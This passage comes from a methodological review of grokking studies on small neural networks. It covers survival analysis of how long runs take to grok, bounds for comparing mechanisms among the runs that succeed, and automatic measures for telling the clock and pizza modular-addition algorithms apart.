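| Width | 128, 256, 512 |
| Share of data for training | 30%, 50%, 70%, 97% |
| Learning rate | 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 |
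| Weight decay | 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 |

There are 384 configurations, each trained with AdamW from a single seed for up to 150,000 steps. Of these, 28 diverged, mostly at high learning rates combined with low decay. Another 297 grokked, meaning they reached 95% held-out accuracy, and the remaining 59 were unfinished. Kataria reports a grok rate of 83%, which is 297 of the 356 runs that did not diverge. Of all 384 runs, 77% grokked, 7% diverged and 15% were unfinished.

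Kataria fitted a power law to the 297 successes:

time to grok ∝ width^−0.27 × data^−2.04 × rate^−0.50 × decay^−0.64

An exponent of −2.04 means that doubling the share of training data divides the time to grok by 2^2.04, or about 4.1. Doubling the decay divides it by 1.6, doubling the learning rate by 1.4 and doubling the width by 1.2. The formula explains 73% of the variance in the logarithm of the time to grok, or 82% with terms that let the effect of one setting depend on another. When Kataria held out all runs at one value of a setting and predicted their times from the rest, the typical error was a factor of about 1.5. One prediction in ten was off by a larger factor, with a threshold between 2.5 and 3.4 depending on the setting.

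Three of Kataria's four explanations of the interaction terms contradict the terms' signs. The term for data and learning rate is positive, which means that a higher learning rate shortens the time to grok by less when there is more data, but Kataria says that it shortens the time by more. The explanations for width with learning rate and for width with decay are also reversed. The fourth, that stronger decay matters less when data are plentiful, agrees with its term's sign.

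### What the missing 59 runs could change

Fitting only the runs that generalised tends to underestimate the effects of the settings, just as the step budget hid much of the difference in speed between mechanisms A and B in the last section.

Suppose the typical time to grok is 10,000 steps at decay 1 and 100,000 at decay 0.1, so the true exponent for decay is −1. Times at each decay are lognormal, with a standard deviation of a factor of three. With a budget of 150,000 steps, 99% of runs at decay 1 succeed, and the geometric mean of their times is about 9,800 steps. At decay 0.1, only 64% succeed, and the geometric mean for those runs is about 53,000. The slowdown estimated from successful runs is therefore a factor of 5.4 instead of ten, and the estimated exponent is −0.73.

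Kataria's exponents of −0.50 for the learning rate and −0.64 for decay may be too close to zero for this reason. They are therefore only weak evidence against the idea that the time to grok is proportional to the decay timescale, which would make both exponents −1. The timing plots of Pracher and colleagues, which support proportionality, also include only networks that grokked. The finding that data matters more than width is less likely to be an artefact, because the two exponents differ by much more than their standard errors of 0.12 and 0.10.

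Kataria also fitted the power law at each of the four success thresholds mentioned earlier:

| Threshold | Successes | Width | Data | Learning rate | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 301 | −0.28 | −2.15 | −0.49 | −0.60 |
| 90% | 300 | −0.29 | −2.05 | −0.48 | −0.61 |
| 95% | 297 | −0.27 | −2.04 | −0.50 | −0.64 |
| 99% | 287 | −0.19 | −1.88 | −0.53 | −0.68 |

All four fits use nearly the same successful runs, and even the lowest threshold leaves out 55 failed runs, so the table can't show how much those failures matter.

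A better check is the Weibull model that Kataria fitted to all 356 runs, treating the 59 failures as censored at 150,000 steps. In this *accelerated failure time* model, each setting multiplies the time to grok by a constant factor. Kataria reports that the coefficients have the same signs as those of the power law but does not give their sizes, so readers cannot tell whether including the failures would change the exponent for decay from −0.64 to −0.7 or to −1.

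The model's *concordance* was 0.71, meaning that it correctly predicted which run grokked first in 71% of the pairs where the data show the order, compared with 50% for guessing.

Kataria also estimated k = 1.4 and took this to mean that a network accelerates once it begins to generalise. But the hazard is only the chance that a run which has not yet grokked will do so soon, and it can rise even if every network improves at a steady speed. For example, if all runs needed between 9,000 and 11,000 steps, the hazard would be zero at first and then very high. In this model, k mainly describes how much the times vary among runs with the same settings. When k is 1.4, one standard deviation is about a factor of 2.5.

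### One seed per configuration

Because the main sweep used only one seed, Kataria retrained ten configurations with five seeds each and measured the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the time to grok divided by its mean. The median was 8%, and the maximum was 18%, for a configuration with learning rate 0.001 and decay 0.1.

The paper's table contradicts its stated maximum coefficient of variation of 18%. For division with width 512, 97% of the data, learning rate 0.01 and decay 3, the mean was 350 steps and the standard deviation 238, which gives a coefficient of variation of 68%. One of the five seeds never grokked. The configuration that the paper says has the 18% maximum is not among the ten in the table.

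A standard deviation of 238 steps is small next to a budget of 150,000, so the 68% figure does not by itself make the power law unreliable. The failed seed matters more. It was trained at the highest decay in the study, in a configuration where the successful seeds took only a few hundred steps, so the step limit cannot explain its failure. A coefficient of variation calculated from times to grok also leaves out any seed that never grokked.

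Kataria chose the ten configurations to cover the range of times to grok. They presumably all grokked in the main sweep, since a failed run has no such time. The repeats therefore provide little evidence about the 59 failures, some of which might have succeeded with another seed. Retraining a random sample of the failed configurations would be more informative.

### Does a decay below 1 prevent grokking?

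Kataria concludes that a weight decay below about 1 suppresses generalisation however long training lasts. Kataria's explanation is that a memorising network is stable below this value, so it would keep memorising with further training.

In the same study, many runs grokked at decays well below 1, so such decays do not prevent grokking. Six of the ten repeated configurations had a decay of 0.1 or 0.3, and all 30 of their runs grokked, although these were not a random sample of low-decay configurations. In the main sweep, Kataria says that fewer than 60% of runs grokked at decay 0.1. If this figure leaves out diverged runs, as the overall 83% does, at least about two thirds of the runs at decay 0.3 must have grokked, because there were only 59 failures altogether.

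The failures don't show that grokking was permanently suppressed either. Manir and Rupa trained three transformers with decay 0.1 for up to 400,000 steps, and all three grokked, with a mean delay of about 203,000 steps after fitting the training data. At least one of them needed more than 150,000 steps and would have counted as a failure under Kataria's limit. Their architecture and share of training data differed from Kataria's, so this doesn't prove that Kataria's networks would have grokked with more steps.

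The theory of Pracher and colleagues predicts how far longer training would move the boundary. When decay is weak, the learning rate needed to grok within T steps is proportional to 1/(decay × T), so doubling T halves the decay needed at a given learning rate.

Kataria says the run logs are public, so other researchers could draw a cumulative incidence curve for each decay value. If the curve for decay 0.1 is still rising at step 150,000, more time would probably have produced more successes. If it is flat from step 50,000 onwards, the case for suppression is stronger.

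### Comparing mechanisms among successful runs

Survival analysis helps researchers study the time to grok, but it doesn't help them compare mechanisms. A failed network's mechanism is undefined rather than merely unobserved, so researchers can compare only the successful runs, and a change in settings can alter which runs succeed.

Excluding runs that never generalised does not undermine a claim about the order of events within successful runs, as in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*. It becomes a problem when a study claims that a setting changes the mechanism.

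Suppose a researcher trains 100 runs at low weight decay and 100 at high decay, and looks for a mechanism M:

| | Low decay | High decay |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that grok | 60 | 90 |
| Successful runs that use M | 30 | 54 |
| Share of successes that use M | 50% | 60% |

The share rises by 10 percentage points, but higher decay may not have led any network to use M. The high-decay group may include 30 networks that would have failed at low decay, and these may favour M for other reasons. Medical statisticians call this problem *truncation by death*, because quality of life, for example, is undefined for a patient who has died. Zehavi and Nevo (2021) explain in *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* that simply comparing the survivors in two groups does not measure a causal effect.

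One alternative is to measure the share of all runs that both grok and use M, which rises from 30% to 54%. Weight decay does cause this increase, but the measure combines its effect on grokking with its effect on the mechanism, and here most of the increase could come from the higher grok rate.

To isolate the effect on the mechanism, the researcher can ask about the runs that would grok at *both* decays. These runs have a mechanism under either setting, so the comparison is meaningful. But when each decay is tested on a separate group of runs, the researcher can't tell which of the 90 high-decay successes would also have grokked at the lower decay.

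*Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2009) shows how to set limits on such an effect without identifying the individuals. It studied whether a US job-training programme raised wages, but the programme also changed who had a job, and people without jobs had no wage to compare. The method assumes *monotonicity*, which means the treatment changes who is observed in only one direction. In the example, this means every run that groks at low decay would also grok at high decay.

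Under this assumption, all 60 low-decay successes would grok at either setting, and 50% of them use M at low decay. The 90 high-decay successes are then made up of 60 runs of the same kind and 30 that needed the higher decay. The limits come from the two most extreme ways to divide the 54 networks that use M:

- If all 30 extra runs use M, only 24 of the other 60 do. Their share is 40%, which is 10 points lower than at low decay.
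- If none of the 30 extra runs use M, all 54 are among the other 60. Their share is 90%, which is 40 points higher.

The effect for runs that would grok at both decays therefore lies between −10 and +40 points, so higher decay could make M less common, have no effect, or make it much more common. This range is calculated as if the observed shares were exact. With 100 runs per group, random variation adds uncertainty at both ends, which the researcher can estimate by repeatedly resampling the runs and recalculating the limits.

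These bounds get closer together as the two grok rates do. In the job-training study, Lee could bound the effect on wages at week 90 between 4.2% and 4.3%, even though about 54% of people had no wage. The width of the range depends on how much the share of people observed differs between the groups, not on how many people are missing overall. In a grokking study, a longer training budget that brings both rates close to 100% would narrow the range in the same way.

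Lee's method also corrects the earlier example with mechanisms A and B, in which doubling the decay halved every run's time to grok. A's share of successful runs fell by 18 points, but the method gives a range of −34 to +14 points, which includes the true effect of zero.

### When higher decay makes some runs fail

A higher grok rate does not establish monotonicity, because monotonicity is a claim about individual runs. If the rate across 100 runs rises from 60% to 90%, higher decay may have made 30 of the failed runs succeed without making any successful run fail, or it may have made all 40 failed runs succeed and ten of the 60 successful runs fail.

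Too much weight decay can prevent a network from fitting even its training data. Manir and Rupa's four-layer networks grokked from all three seeds at decay 0.001, but at 0.002 none memorised the training pairs. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, the grok rate rose with decay and then fell to zero. Near such a limit, the same increase in decay may help one seed and prevent another from learning.

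Even a few exceptions to monotonicity can make Lee's limits miss the true effect. In an example from *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (Okamoto, 2023), the treatment has no effect on the outcome, but 2.5% of the population violate monotonicity. Lee's method gives a range of 0.02 to 1.46, which excludes zero. Okamoto's alternative assumes only that at least a stated share of the people observed without treatment would also be observed with it. Setting this share at 95% gives a range of −0.04 to 1.53, which includes zero.

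The table applies these ideas to the 200 runs in the example.

| Assumption about the 60 low-decay successes | Range for the effect on M |
|---|---|
| All would grok at high decay | −10 to +40 points |
| At least 95% would, and the exceptions use M as often as the rest | −13 to +45 points |
| No assumption about how many would | −32 to +60 points |

The last row uses a method that Lee credits to Zhang and Rubin. Since the grok rates of 60% and 90% add up to 150%, at least 50 of every 100 runs must grok at both decays. The range allows for the most extreme mechanisms among those 50. The method works only when the two rates add up to more than 100%. With rates of 30% and 60%, it's possible that no run groks at both decays, and the data would set no useful limit.

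Monotonicity may be a reasonable assumption for some configurations but not others. Semenova (2020), in *Better Lee Bounds*, found that it failed for the job-training programme as a whole, and instead assumed it only within groups of people with similar characteristics. A grokking study could assume it separately at each learning rate. Raising the decay might help some networks and hurt none at a low learning rate, where networks run out of time, and do the reverse at a high one, where they struggle to fit the training data. The researcher would then calculate limits for each learning rate, swapping the roles of the two decays where the higher one hurts.

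### Using grok times and paired seeds

The time to grok can help identify the runs that needed higher decay. *Using Survival Information in Truncation by Death Problems Without the Monotonicity Assumption* (Yang, 2018) narrows the limits in medical studies by using detailed survival times. A simple version for grokking assumes that changing the decay does not change the order in which runs grok. The first 60 of the 90 high-decay runs to grok would then also have grokked at low decay. If 33 of those 60 use M, the share is 55%, and the estimated effect is +5 points.

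In the example with mechanisms A and B, this assumption is true. The runs that grok within 20,000 steps at the lower decay are the same ones that grok within 10,000 at the higher decay. Keeping only those runs gives A a share of 84% at both decays, which correctly shows no effect. But if decay speeds up one mechanism more than the other, the order in which runs grok changes and the estimate can be wrong.

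Researchers who train networks can also run the same seed under both settings, which has no equivalent in a medical trial. Suppose that, of 100 seeds, 58 grok at both decays, two only at low decay and 32 only at high decay. Researchers can then compare the mechanisms of those 58 pairs directly, without Lee's limits. The two seeds that grokked only at low decay would show that monotonicity did not hold exactly in these runs.

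A paired study still leaves some uncertainty, because rounding errors can change whether a seed groks. If the researcher repeated the study on another machine, some of the 58 pairs might drop out and others might take their place. Repeating a sample of pairs with the same seeds and settings but a different thread count would show how much the group changes and whether the effect on the mechanism changes with it.

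## Identifying the mechanism in every network

To make the comparisons at the end of the last section, researchers must know which successful networks used mechanism M. Finding this out by hand is slow. Nanda and colleagues spent most of a paper on one network, and even at one network a day, 300 networks would take more than a working year. A population study therefore needs an *automatic measure*, a number that a program can compute for any trained network and which differs between mechanisms.

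Accuracy cannot identify a network's mechanism because, as *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) points out, two networks can compute exactly the same function in different ways. A measure of mechanism has to use the network's internal workings, or finer details of its output than whether the answer is right. In the best-known example from modular addition, Zhong and colleagues designed measures to distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm.

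### How the pizza mechanism works

Like the clock, the pizza starts by placing a and b on a circle, at the angles wa and wb. It then averages the two points, which requires only addition, whereas the clock has to multiply cosines and sines. These identities give the position of the midpoint:

(cos(wa) + cos(wb))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2)

(sin(wa) + sin(wb))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × sin(w(a + b)/2)

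The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre at the angle w(a + b)/2, half the angle of the sum. Its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on the same line, and the lines for different answers divide the disc into the slices that give the mechanism its name.

The network still has to double the midpoint's angle. Doubling also removes any ambiguity about which side of the centre the midpoint is on, because directions 180 degrees apart become identical when doubled. A network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is within about 0.17 of cos 2t. The ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can compute these absolute values because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

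In the earlier example of 8 + 7 modulo 12 at frequency 1, the points are at 240 and 210 degrees, so their midpoint is at 225 degrees, 0.97 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 450 degrees, which is the same as 90 degrees and represents 3. For 0 + 3, the midpoint is at 45 degrees, 0.71 from the centre, and doubling the angle also gives 90 degrees.

The two mechanisms give a candidate answer c these scores:

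clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm do poorly on opposite points. For 2 and 8, every candidate answer scores zero. Their points have the same midpoint as the points for 1 and 7, although the first pair sums to 10 and the second to 8. With an odd modulus, no two points are exactly opposite, but at modulus 59 the factor still falls as low as 0.027. Using several frequencies helps, because two numbers nearly opposite at one frequency can be close together at another.

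Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* how trained networks with constant attention double the angle. Each neuron responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction, φ, and pushes the output towards the angle 2φ. The neurons' directions are spread roughly evenly around the circle. For any midpoint, the most active neurons are those whose directions are closest to its own, and their combined output points at about twice its angle. Adding up the neurons' outputs is like estimating the area under a curve with rectangles. In the network they studied most closely, this estimate was off by 3 to 5%, depending on the frequency.

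### Three automatic measures

Zhong and colleagues developed their measures from two one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 59. Model A has constant attention and uses the pizza algorithm, while Model B has ordinary attention and uses the clock algorithm.

*Gradient symmetricity* measures whether the two inputs affect the scores in the same way. For a chosen a, b and c, the researcher calculates the direction in which a small change to the embedding of a (the list of numbers that represents it inside the network) would raise the score of c fastest, and does the same for b. The cosine similarity of these two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Zhong and colleagues averaged it over 100 random triples. In the pizza, only the sum of the two points matters, so the directions are identical. In an exact clock, the directions are at the angles w(c − b) and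 w(c − a), so their similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages to zero over all pairs.

*Distance irrelevance* uses only the scores of correct answers. It is the standard deviation of these scores among pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation among all pairs. If the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation among all pairs is 2, distance irrelevance is 0.2. A low value means that the difference between the inputs explains most of the variation in scores, as expected from the pizza algorithm's extra factor.

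*Circularity* measures whether the embeddings form circles. The researcher finds the four directions in which the embeddings vary most, called principal components. For each direction, the researcher calculates the share of the variation that a wave of a single frequency can explain. Circularity is the average of the four shares.

| Measure | Exact clock | Model B | Exact pizza | Model A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
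| Gradient symmetricity | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Distance irrelevance | Undefined | 0.85 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Circularity | 1 | About 0.998 | 1 | About 0.998 |

Distance irrelevance is undefined for an exact clock because every correct answer scores 1, so both standard deviations are zero. In a real clock network, the value depends on small departures from the formula. When Zhong and colleagues isolated Model B's circles, they found that the correct scores varied with a + b, which the formula does not predict. They suggest that the last step of the mechanism is imperfect.

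Gradient symmetricity partly reflects the architecture. Constant attention adds the two inputs before the neurons receive them, so a value near 1 is likely whatever the neurons compute. Zhong and colleagues use a high value only to rule out the clock, and treat low distance irrelevance as the deciding evidence for the pizza. Circularity can't distinguish the two mechanisms, because both start from circular embeddings.

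### From pizza to clock

To find out when each mechanism appears, Zhong and colleagues introduced an *attention rate* between 0 and 1. At rate 0 the attention is constant, as in Model A. At rate 1 it is ordinary attention, as in Model B, and values in between mix the two. They drew the rate at random for every run in three sets of experiments:

- one-layer networks of width 128
- one-layer networks with widths between 32 and 512, drawn uniformly on a logarithmic scale
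- networks of width 128 with two, three or four layers

In the one-layer networks, the transition from mostly pizza to mostly clock came at a higher attention rate when the networks were wider. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because each attention weight is still a single number.

If this trend continued, a wide enough network should learn the pizza even with ordinary attention. They tried width 1,024 and, "after several tries", found a circular network with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. This network is a pizza by their definition, so it may be a counterexample even to the narrower claim from the first section, that transformers with ordinary attention always use the clock. The paper does not say how many tries failed, so we can't tell how common such networks are.

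### What the circularity filter removed

For their main plots, Zhong and colleagues first applied their 100% accuracy threshold, then kept only networks with a circularity of at least 99.5%. The second filter removed far more networks than the first.

| Layers | Networks that count as circular | Not circular, per 1,000 networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.31% | About 660 |
| 2 | 9.95% | About 900 |
| 3 | 11.55% | About 880 |
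| 4 | 6.08% | About 940 |

The paper says that the clock and the pizza are the dominant algorithms among networks with circular embeddings, which make up about 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% of the four-layer ones. Even if every circular network used one of the two mechanisms, those percentages would only be lower bounds on the pair's share of all networks. The true shares could be much higher, since a network that fails the filter may still use either mechanism, but the claim that small transformers add with a clock or a pizza goes well beyond the evidence.

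Some of the excluded networks clearly arranged their embeddings differently. Zhong and colleagues show one whose main component was close to a straight line and another whose embeddings traced a looping curve in three dimensions. They left identifying the algorithms of such networks to later work.

Other networks may have failed for less interesting reasons. The threshold is so strict that a network with three perfect waves and a fourth component that is 97% wave fails, with a circularity of 99.25%. Principal component analysis can also mix two circles that are almost equally strong. Each component is then a blend of two frequencies and scores poorly, even though both circles are present. A researcher could test for this by looking for pairs of frequencies without using the principal components.

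The filter also affects the comparison between attention rates. Non-circular networks appeared at low rates, where the pizza is common, so the main plots may leave out more networks at low rates than at high ones.

To their credit, Zhong and colleagues give the percentages above and publish plots of the one-layer networks without the circularity filter, which they describe as noisier. They also repeated the experiment with separate embeddings for the two inputs, where they could not use the filter because circularity is not well defined, and still saw the transition. So the filter did not create the change in the scores. But the meaning of the scores is less certain in a non-circular network, because their formulas assume circles.

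Labelling the remaining networks requires a method that can also find unknown mechanisms. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) notes that earlier work on the clock had to guess the mechanism, design probes for it and check circuits by hand, and proposes an automated way to extract a network's computation without assuming its form. Its modular addition example covers only three networks, all of which developed a rotation when they grokked, so it does not show how the method would handle a line or a looping curve.

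Networks can also be dropped from the denominator during follow-up checks. Yip and colleagues trained constant-attention networks from 151 seeds to see whether their explanation held beyond the network they had studied closely. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, and the later checks covered only these "good" models. In 78 of the 100, the neurons' output angles closely matched twice their input angles at every key frequency, and in 54 the neurons' directions were roughly evenly spread. These are 52% and 36% of all 151 networks. The number that passed all three checks must be between 32 and 54, or 21 to 36% of the total. Some of the 51 excluded networks may come close to fitting the explanation, since 27 of them had mismatched frequencies in fewer than 10 of their 512 neurons.

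### Hybrids and continuous scores

All three measures are continuous, so labelling a network requires a cut-off. Zhong and colleagues say that distance irrelevance is typically between 0 and 0.4 for the pizza and between 0.4 and 1 for the clock, but they used a cut-off of 0.6 in their main plots. A network at 0.5 would be a typical clock according to the text but on the pizza side in the plots. If many networks have values between 0.4 and 0.6, the choice of cut-off could change the share of pizzas considerably.

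Some intermediate values may come from real hybrids. A network uses several circles, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that some may work as clocks and others as pizzas. From an average over the whole network, a researcher cannot distinguish such a mixture from a network whose circles all do something in between. The researcher can instead keep only one circle at a time and calculate the measures for each, and might then report "three pizza circles and one clock circle" rather than a single label.

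A study should publish the full distribution of scores, report the share of networks that use each mechanism at more than one cut-off, and include a category for unclear networks. *Same behavior, different mechanism* gives a more formal reason for this. It treats a claim about a mechanism as a statement that some quantity exceeds a cut-off, and shows that the evidence needed depends on how far the network is from the nearest network for which the claim would be false. A network close to the cut-off therefore needs more testing than a clear case before it gets a label.

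### Testing a measure on known constructions

The easiest test is to apply the measure to mechanisms the researcher has built. A program can generate scores from the clock formula, the pizza formula and mixtures of both, then add noise. This would show, for example, that distance irrelevance fails for an exact clock. The test set should also include constructions that use neither mechanism, because a measure that separates clocks from pizzas may still confidently label them as one or the other.

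*Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* includes a control of this kind, a lookup table that gives the correct answer for training pairs and nothing for the rest. Researchers sometimes filter a network's internal state to keep only the Fourier components that depend on a + b, then check whether the network still answers correctly. The paper shows that this filter is equivalent to averaging over all pairs with the same sum. After filtering, the lookup table reaches 100% accuracy if the training set includes at least one pair for every sum. At modulus 113 with 30% of pairs used for training, each sum has about 34 training pairs. High accuracy after filtering is therefore not evidence that a network uses the clock or has learned to add at all.

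Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, trained 703 networks of each of four architectures and calculated gradient symmetricity over all 205,379 triples instead of a random 100. In one of the two architectures without attention, networks added the two embeddings and had high gradient symmetricity and low distance irrelevance, as in the pizza algorithm. In the other, networks placed the embeddings side by side and had the opposite pattern, as in the clock algorithm. So a clock-like pair of scores does not establish that a network multiplies its inputs through attention.

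The scores of the networks with constant and ordinary attention overlapped substantially, and neither measure always separated the two groups. The measures may still have labelled every network correctly, because networks with the same architecture can use different mechanisms. Zhong and colleagues had found a pizza network with ordinary attention. The two groups also had different learning rates and weight decays. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the measures mainly detect whether neurons respond to both inputs with the same phase. They also argue that clock and pizza networks share one geometry, which the next section discusses.

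### Interventions on the network

A pattern inside a network may have little to do with its answers. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks trained on so many wrong labels that they could not generalise and reached only 0.40% accuracy. Their weights still largely preserved the phase relationship needed for addition, and idealised networks rebuilt from those phases reached 95.8%. The paper takes this as evidence that grokking sharpens an existing algorithm. Researchers who count mechanisms using phases alone could therefore find a working addition mechanism in networks that get almost every sum wrong.

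An intervention tests a proposed mechanism by changing part of the network and checking whether its answers change as predicted. Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time in the embeddings and removed everything else. Model A's accuracy fell to zero at values of a − b that put the pair nearly opposite each other on the circle, as expected. Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b. Model A's overall accuracy was 32.8% with one circle. With its first six principal components, which form three circles, it reached 91.4%, while Model B reached 100%.

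They also isolated each circle in Model A and compared the resulting scores with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. The formulas are so similar that if a network followed the pizza formula exactly, the clock formula would still explain about 81% of the variance in its scores. At least four of the 27 additional networks that Nanda and colleagues trained in other configurations had a clock fit below that level, so their fits alone are weak evidence for the clock over the pizza.

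A very good fit can be misleading. Yip and colleagues expected the pizza formula to fit their constant-attention network, but the clock formula explained more of the variance in the scores (98%, compared with 86% for the pizza formula). When they considered only the part of the output that came from absolute values, the pizza formula explained 99% and the clock formula 85%.

A weaker signal at twice each neuron's main frequency accounted for the discrepancy. It adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)), which helps the correct answer most when the inputs are opposite each other, exactly where the pizza is weakest. Suppose this term has half the strength of the main one:

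| Angle between the inputs | Pizza factor | Factor with the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 1 | 0.5 |
| 90 degrees | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 180 degrees | 0 | 0.5 |

The combined factor varies much less, so the final scores look like a clock's. A program that labelled networks by their best-fitting formula would therefore have called this one a clock, even though its main component worked as a pizza.

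The extra circles in Model A produce a term of the same form, but removing them cost that network little accuracy. Weight decay may explain the difference. Zhong and colleagues suggest that it weakened the extra circles late in training, and Yip and colleagues used a decay 200 times smaller for half as many epochs. Neither paper tested this explanation. (Anyone comparing the two should also note that Yip and colleagues reverse the attention-rate scale, so that their rate 1 means constant attention.)

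Some studies avoid the problem by making a weaker claim. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* analyses the networks' output scores but deliberately does not say which algorithm each seed uses.

### Checking a random sample by hand

Known constructions are cleaner than trained networks, and researchers usually choose striking examples for close study. They therefore need to inspect a random sample from a population to estimate how often a measure is wrong in it. Zhong and colleagues support their measures with detailed case studies but do not report an error rate from such a sample.

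The sample must include unclear cases. Suppose a measure labels 98% of clear networks correctly but only 60% of unclear ones, and a fifth of the population is unclear. Its overall accuracy is about 90%, but a check that skipped the unclear networks would put it at 98%.

If 240 of 300 networks have clear scores and 60 are near the cut-off, a researcher might inspect 40 at random from each group. This gives more information about the unclear networks than a simple random sample of 80, which would include only about 16 of them. Any estimate for all 300 networks must then count each inspected clear network as six and each unclear one as one and a half, to restore the original proportions.

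The person who inspects the networks shouldn't know their automatic scores or training settings. They should also use evidence that the automatic measure does not use, such as accuracy after isolating each circle, because using the same evidence would itself produce some of the agreement between the hand labels and the scores. They should be able to label a network "hybrid" or "neither". If two people label the same networks independently, their disagreements give some idea of how reliable the hand labels are.

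### Correcting the share for labelling errors

The hand-checked sample gives two error rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of true pizzas that the measure labels as pizzas, and *specificity* is the share of other networks that it correctly labels as something else. Suppose sensitivity is 0.95, specificity is 0.90, and the measure labels 30% of networks as pizzas. The following population of 340 networks fits these figures exactly:

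| | Labelled pizza | Labelled other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Other | 26 | 234 | 260 |
| Total | 102 | 238 | 340 |

The measure finds 102 pizzas, but there are only 80, or 23.5%. It overstates the share even though it misses few pizzas, because there are many more other networks to mislabel. The general correction is:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

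Here that is 0.20/0.85, or 23.5%.

Imperfect specificity is a particular problem for rare mechanisms. With a specificity of 0.90, the measure would label 10% of networks as pizzas even if there were none. An observed share of 10% therefore corrects to zero. A smaller share corrects to a negative number, which means that either the observed share is low by chance or the estimated specificity is wrong.

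Uncertainty in the error rates also makes the corrected share uncertain. If the researcher estimated the specificity of 0.90 from 140 hand-checked networks, its 95% Wilson interval is about 0.84 to 0.94. The corrected share is 18% at the lower end and 27% at the upper end. Training thousands more networks would not narrow that range without more hand-checking or a better measure.

Error rates can also differ between configurations. Suppose 20% of networks are pizzas at both low and high attention rates, and sensitivity is 0.95 at both, but specificity is 0.90 at low rates and 0.98 at high ones. The measure would classify 27% of networks as pizzas at low rates and about 21% at high rates, even though the true share is the same. Before comparing configurations, the researcher should hand-check networks from each and correct each share separately.

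## Comparing mechanisms between groups of networks

Whether two groups of networks use different mechanisms depends on what counts as the same mechanism, even when a study has measured every network reliably. Researchers disagree about this for modular addition. In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued that the clock and the pizza, which the last section treated as two mechanisms, are one.

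### Four levels of sameness

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, point out that studies of universality rarely define "similar". There are at least four possibilities:

| Level | Two networks are the same if | Clock and pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Their weights match once the neurons are in the same order | Different, but so are two clocks from different seeds |
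| Features | They use the same frequencies | Can match or differ, as with any two seeds |
| Geometry | Their internal states form the same shape, such as a disc or a circle | Disputed |
| Abstract algorithm | They follow the same general steps, whichever parts carry them out | Arguably the same |

A comparison has to ignore the order of the neurons, because swapping two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the network's outputs. It is easier to show that two networks are the same at the higher levels, but doing so predicts less. For example, two networks with the same abstract algorithm may still differ in which pairs are difficult for them.

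Sometimes the similarity appears only after the researcher reorders the inputs. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies modular multiplication with a prime modulus, where every nonzero number is a power of one base number. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents, and a transformer trained on multiplication showed the familiar waves once the inputs were ordered by exponent. The paper calls this mechanism universal, although it appeared in about 80% of seeds rather than all of them.

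### One family of solutions, different members

*A Toy Model of Universality* distinguishes two versions of the universality hypothesis. Under *strong* universality, networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. Under *weak* universality, they share underlying principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways.

Chughtai and colleagues tested this on tasks that include modular addition as a special case. In one task, the network receives two of the 120 ways to reorder five objects and predicts the result of applying one after the other. They proposed that networks turn each reordering into a matrix, multiply the two matrices, and compare the product with the matrix for each candidate answer. A consistent way to assign these matrices is called a *representation*.

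The simplest useful representation is a single number, −1 for reorderings that take an odd number of swaps and +1 for the rest. If one input has −1 and the other +1, the answer must have −1, which rules out half of the candidates. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations, with one representation for each frequency, and the algorithm becomes the clock algorithm.

Across 50 seeds, networks most often learned this sign representation and a four-dimensional one. Three others were less common, and a six-dimensional one never appeared, although it could occur in up to 5.8% of such networks and still be missed in 50 runs. Most networks relied on two representations, but some used more. The team also trained 56 transformers and MLPs, using four seeds for each architecture on each of seven tasks. The transformers consistently learned fewer representations. The team concluded that the results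 supported weak but not strong universality.

Later researchers disputed even the shared algorithm. McCracken and colleagues report that Stander and colleagues reverse-engineered networks trained on reorderings under the same conditions and found a different mechanism, based on sets called cosets.

### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken and colleagues used cosets to look for a shared algorithm at a higher level. In modular addition, a coset is a set of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by some factor of the modulus. The Chinese Remainder Theorem gives a way to find a number from several such remainders. For example, 10 is the only number modulo 91 (7 × 13) that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

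A neuron can pick out a coset with a wave. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats exactly every six numbers, so it depends only on the remainder after division by 6. Modulo 67, which is prime, a wave of the same frequency almost repeats. Six steps bring it within 5.4 degrees of a full turn, so 0, 6 and 12 get nearly equal values. McCracken and colleagues call such a group of neighbours on the circle an *approximate coset*. Each frequency then gives approximate information about the sum, and the network combines the frequencies until one answer stands out.

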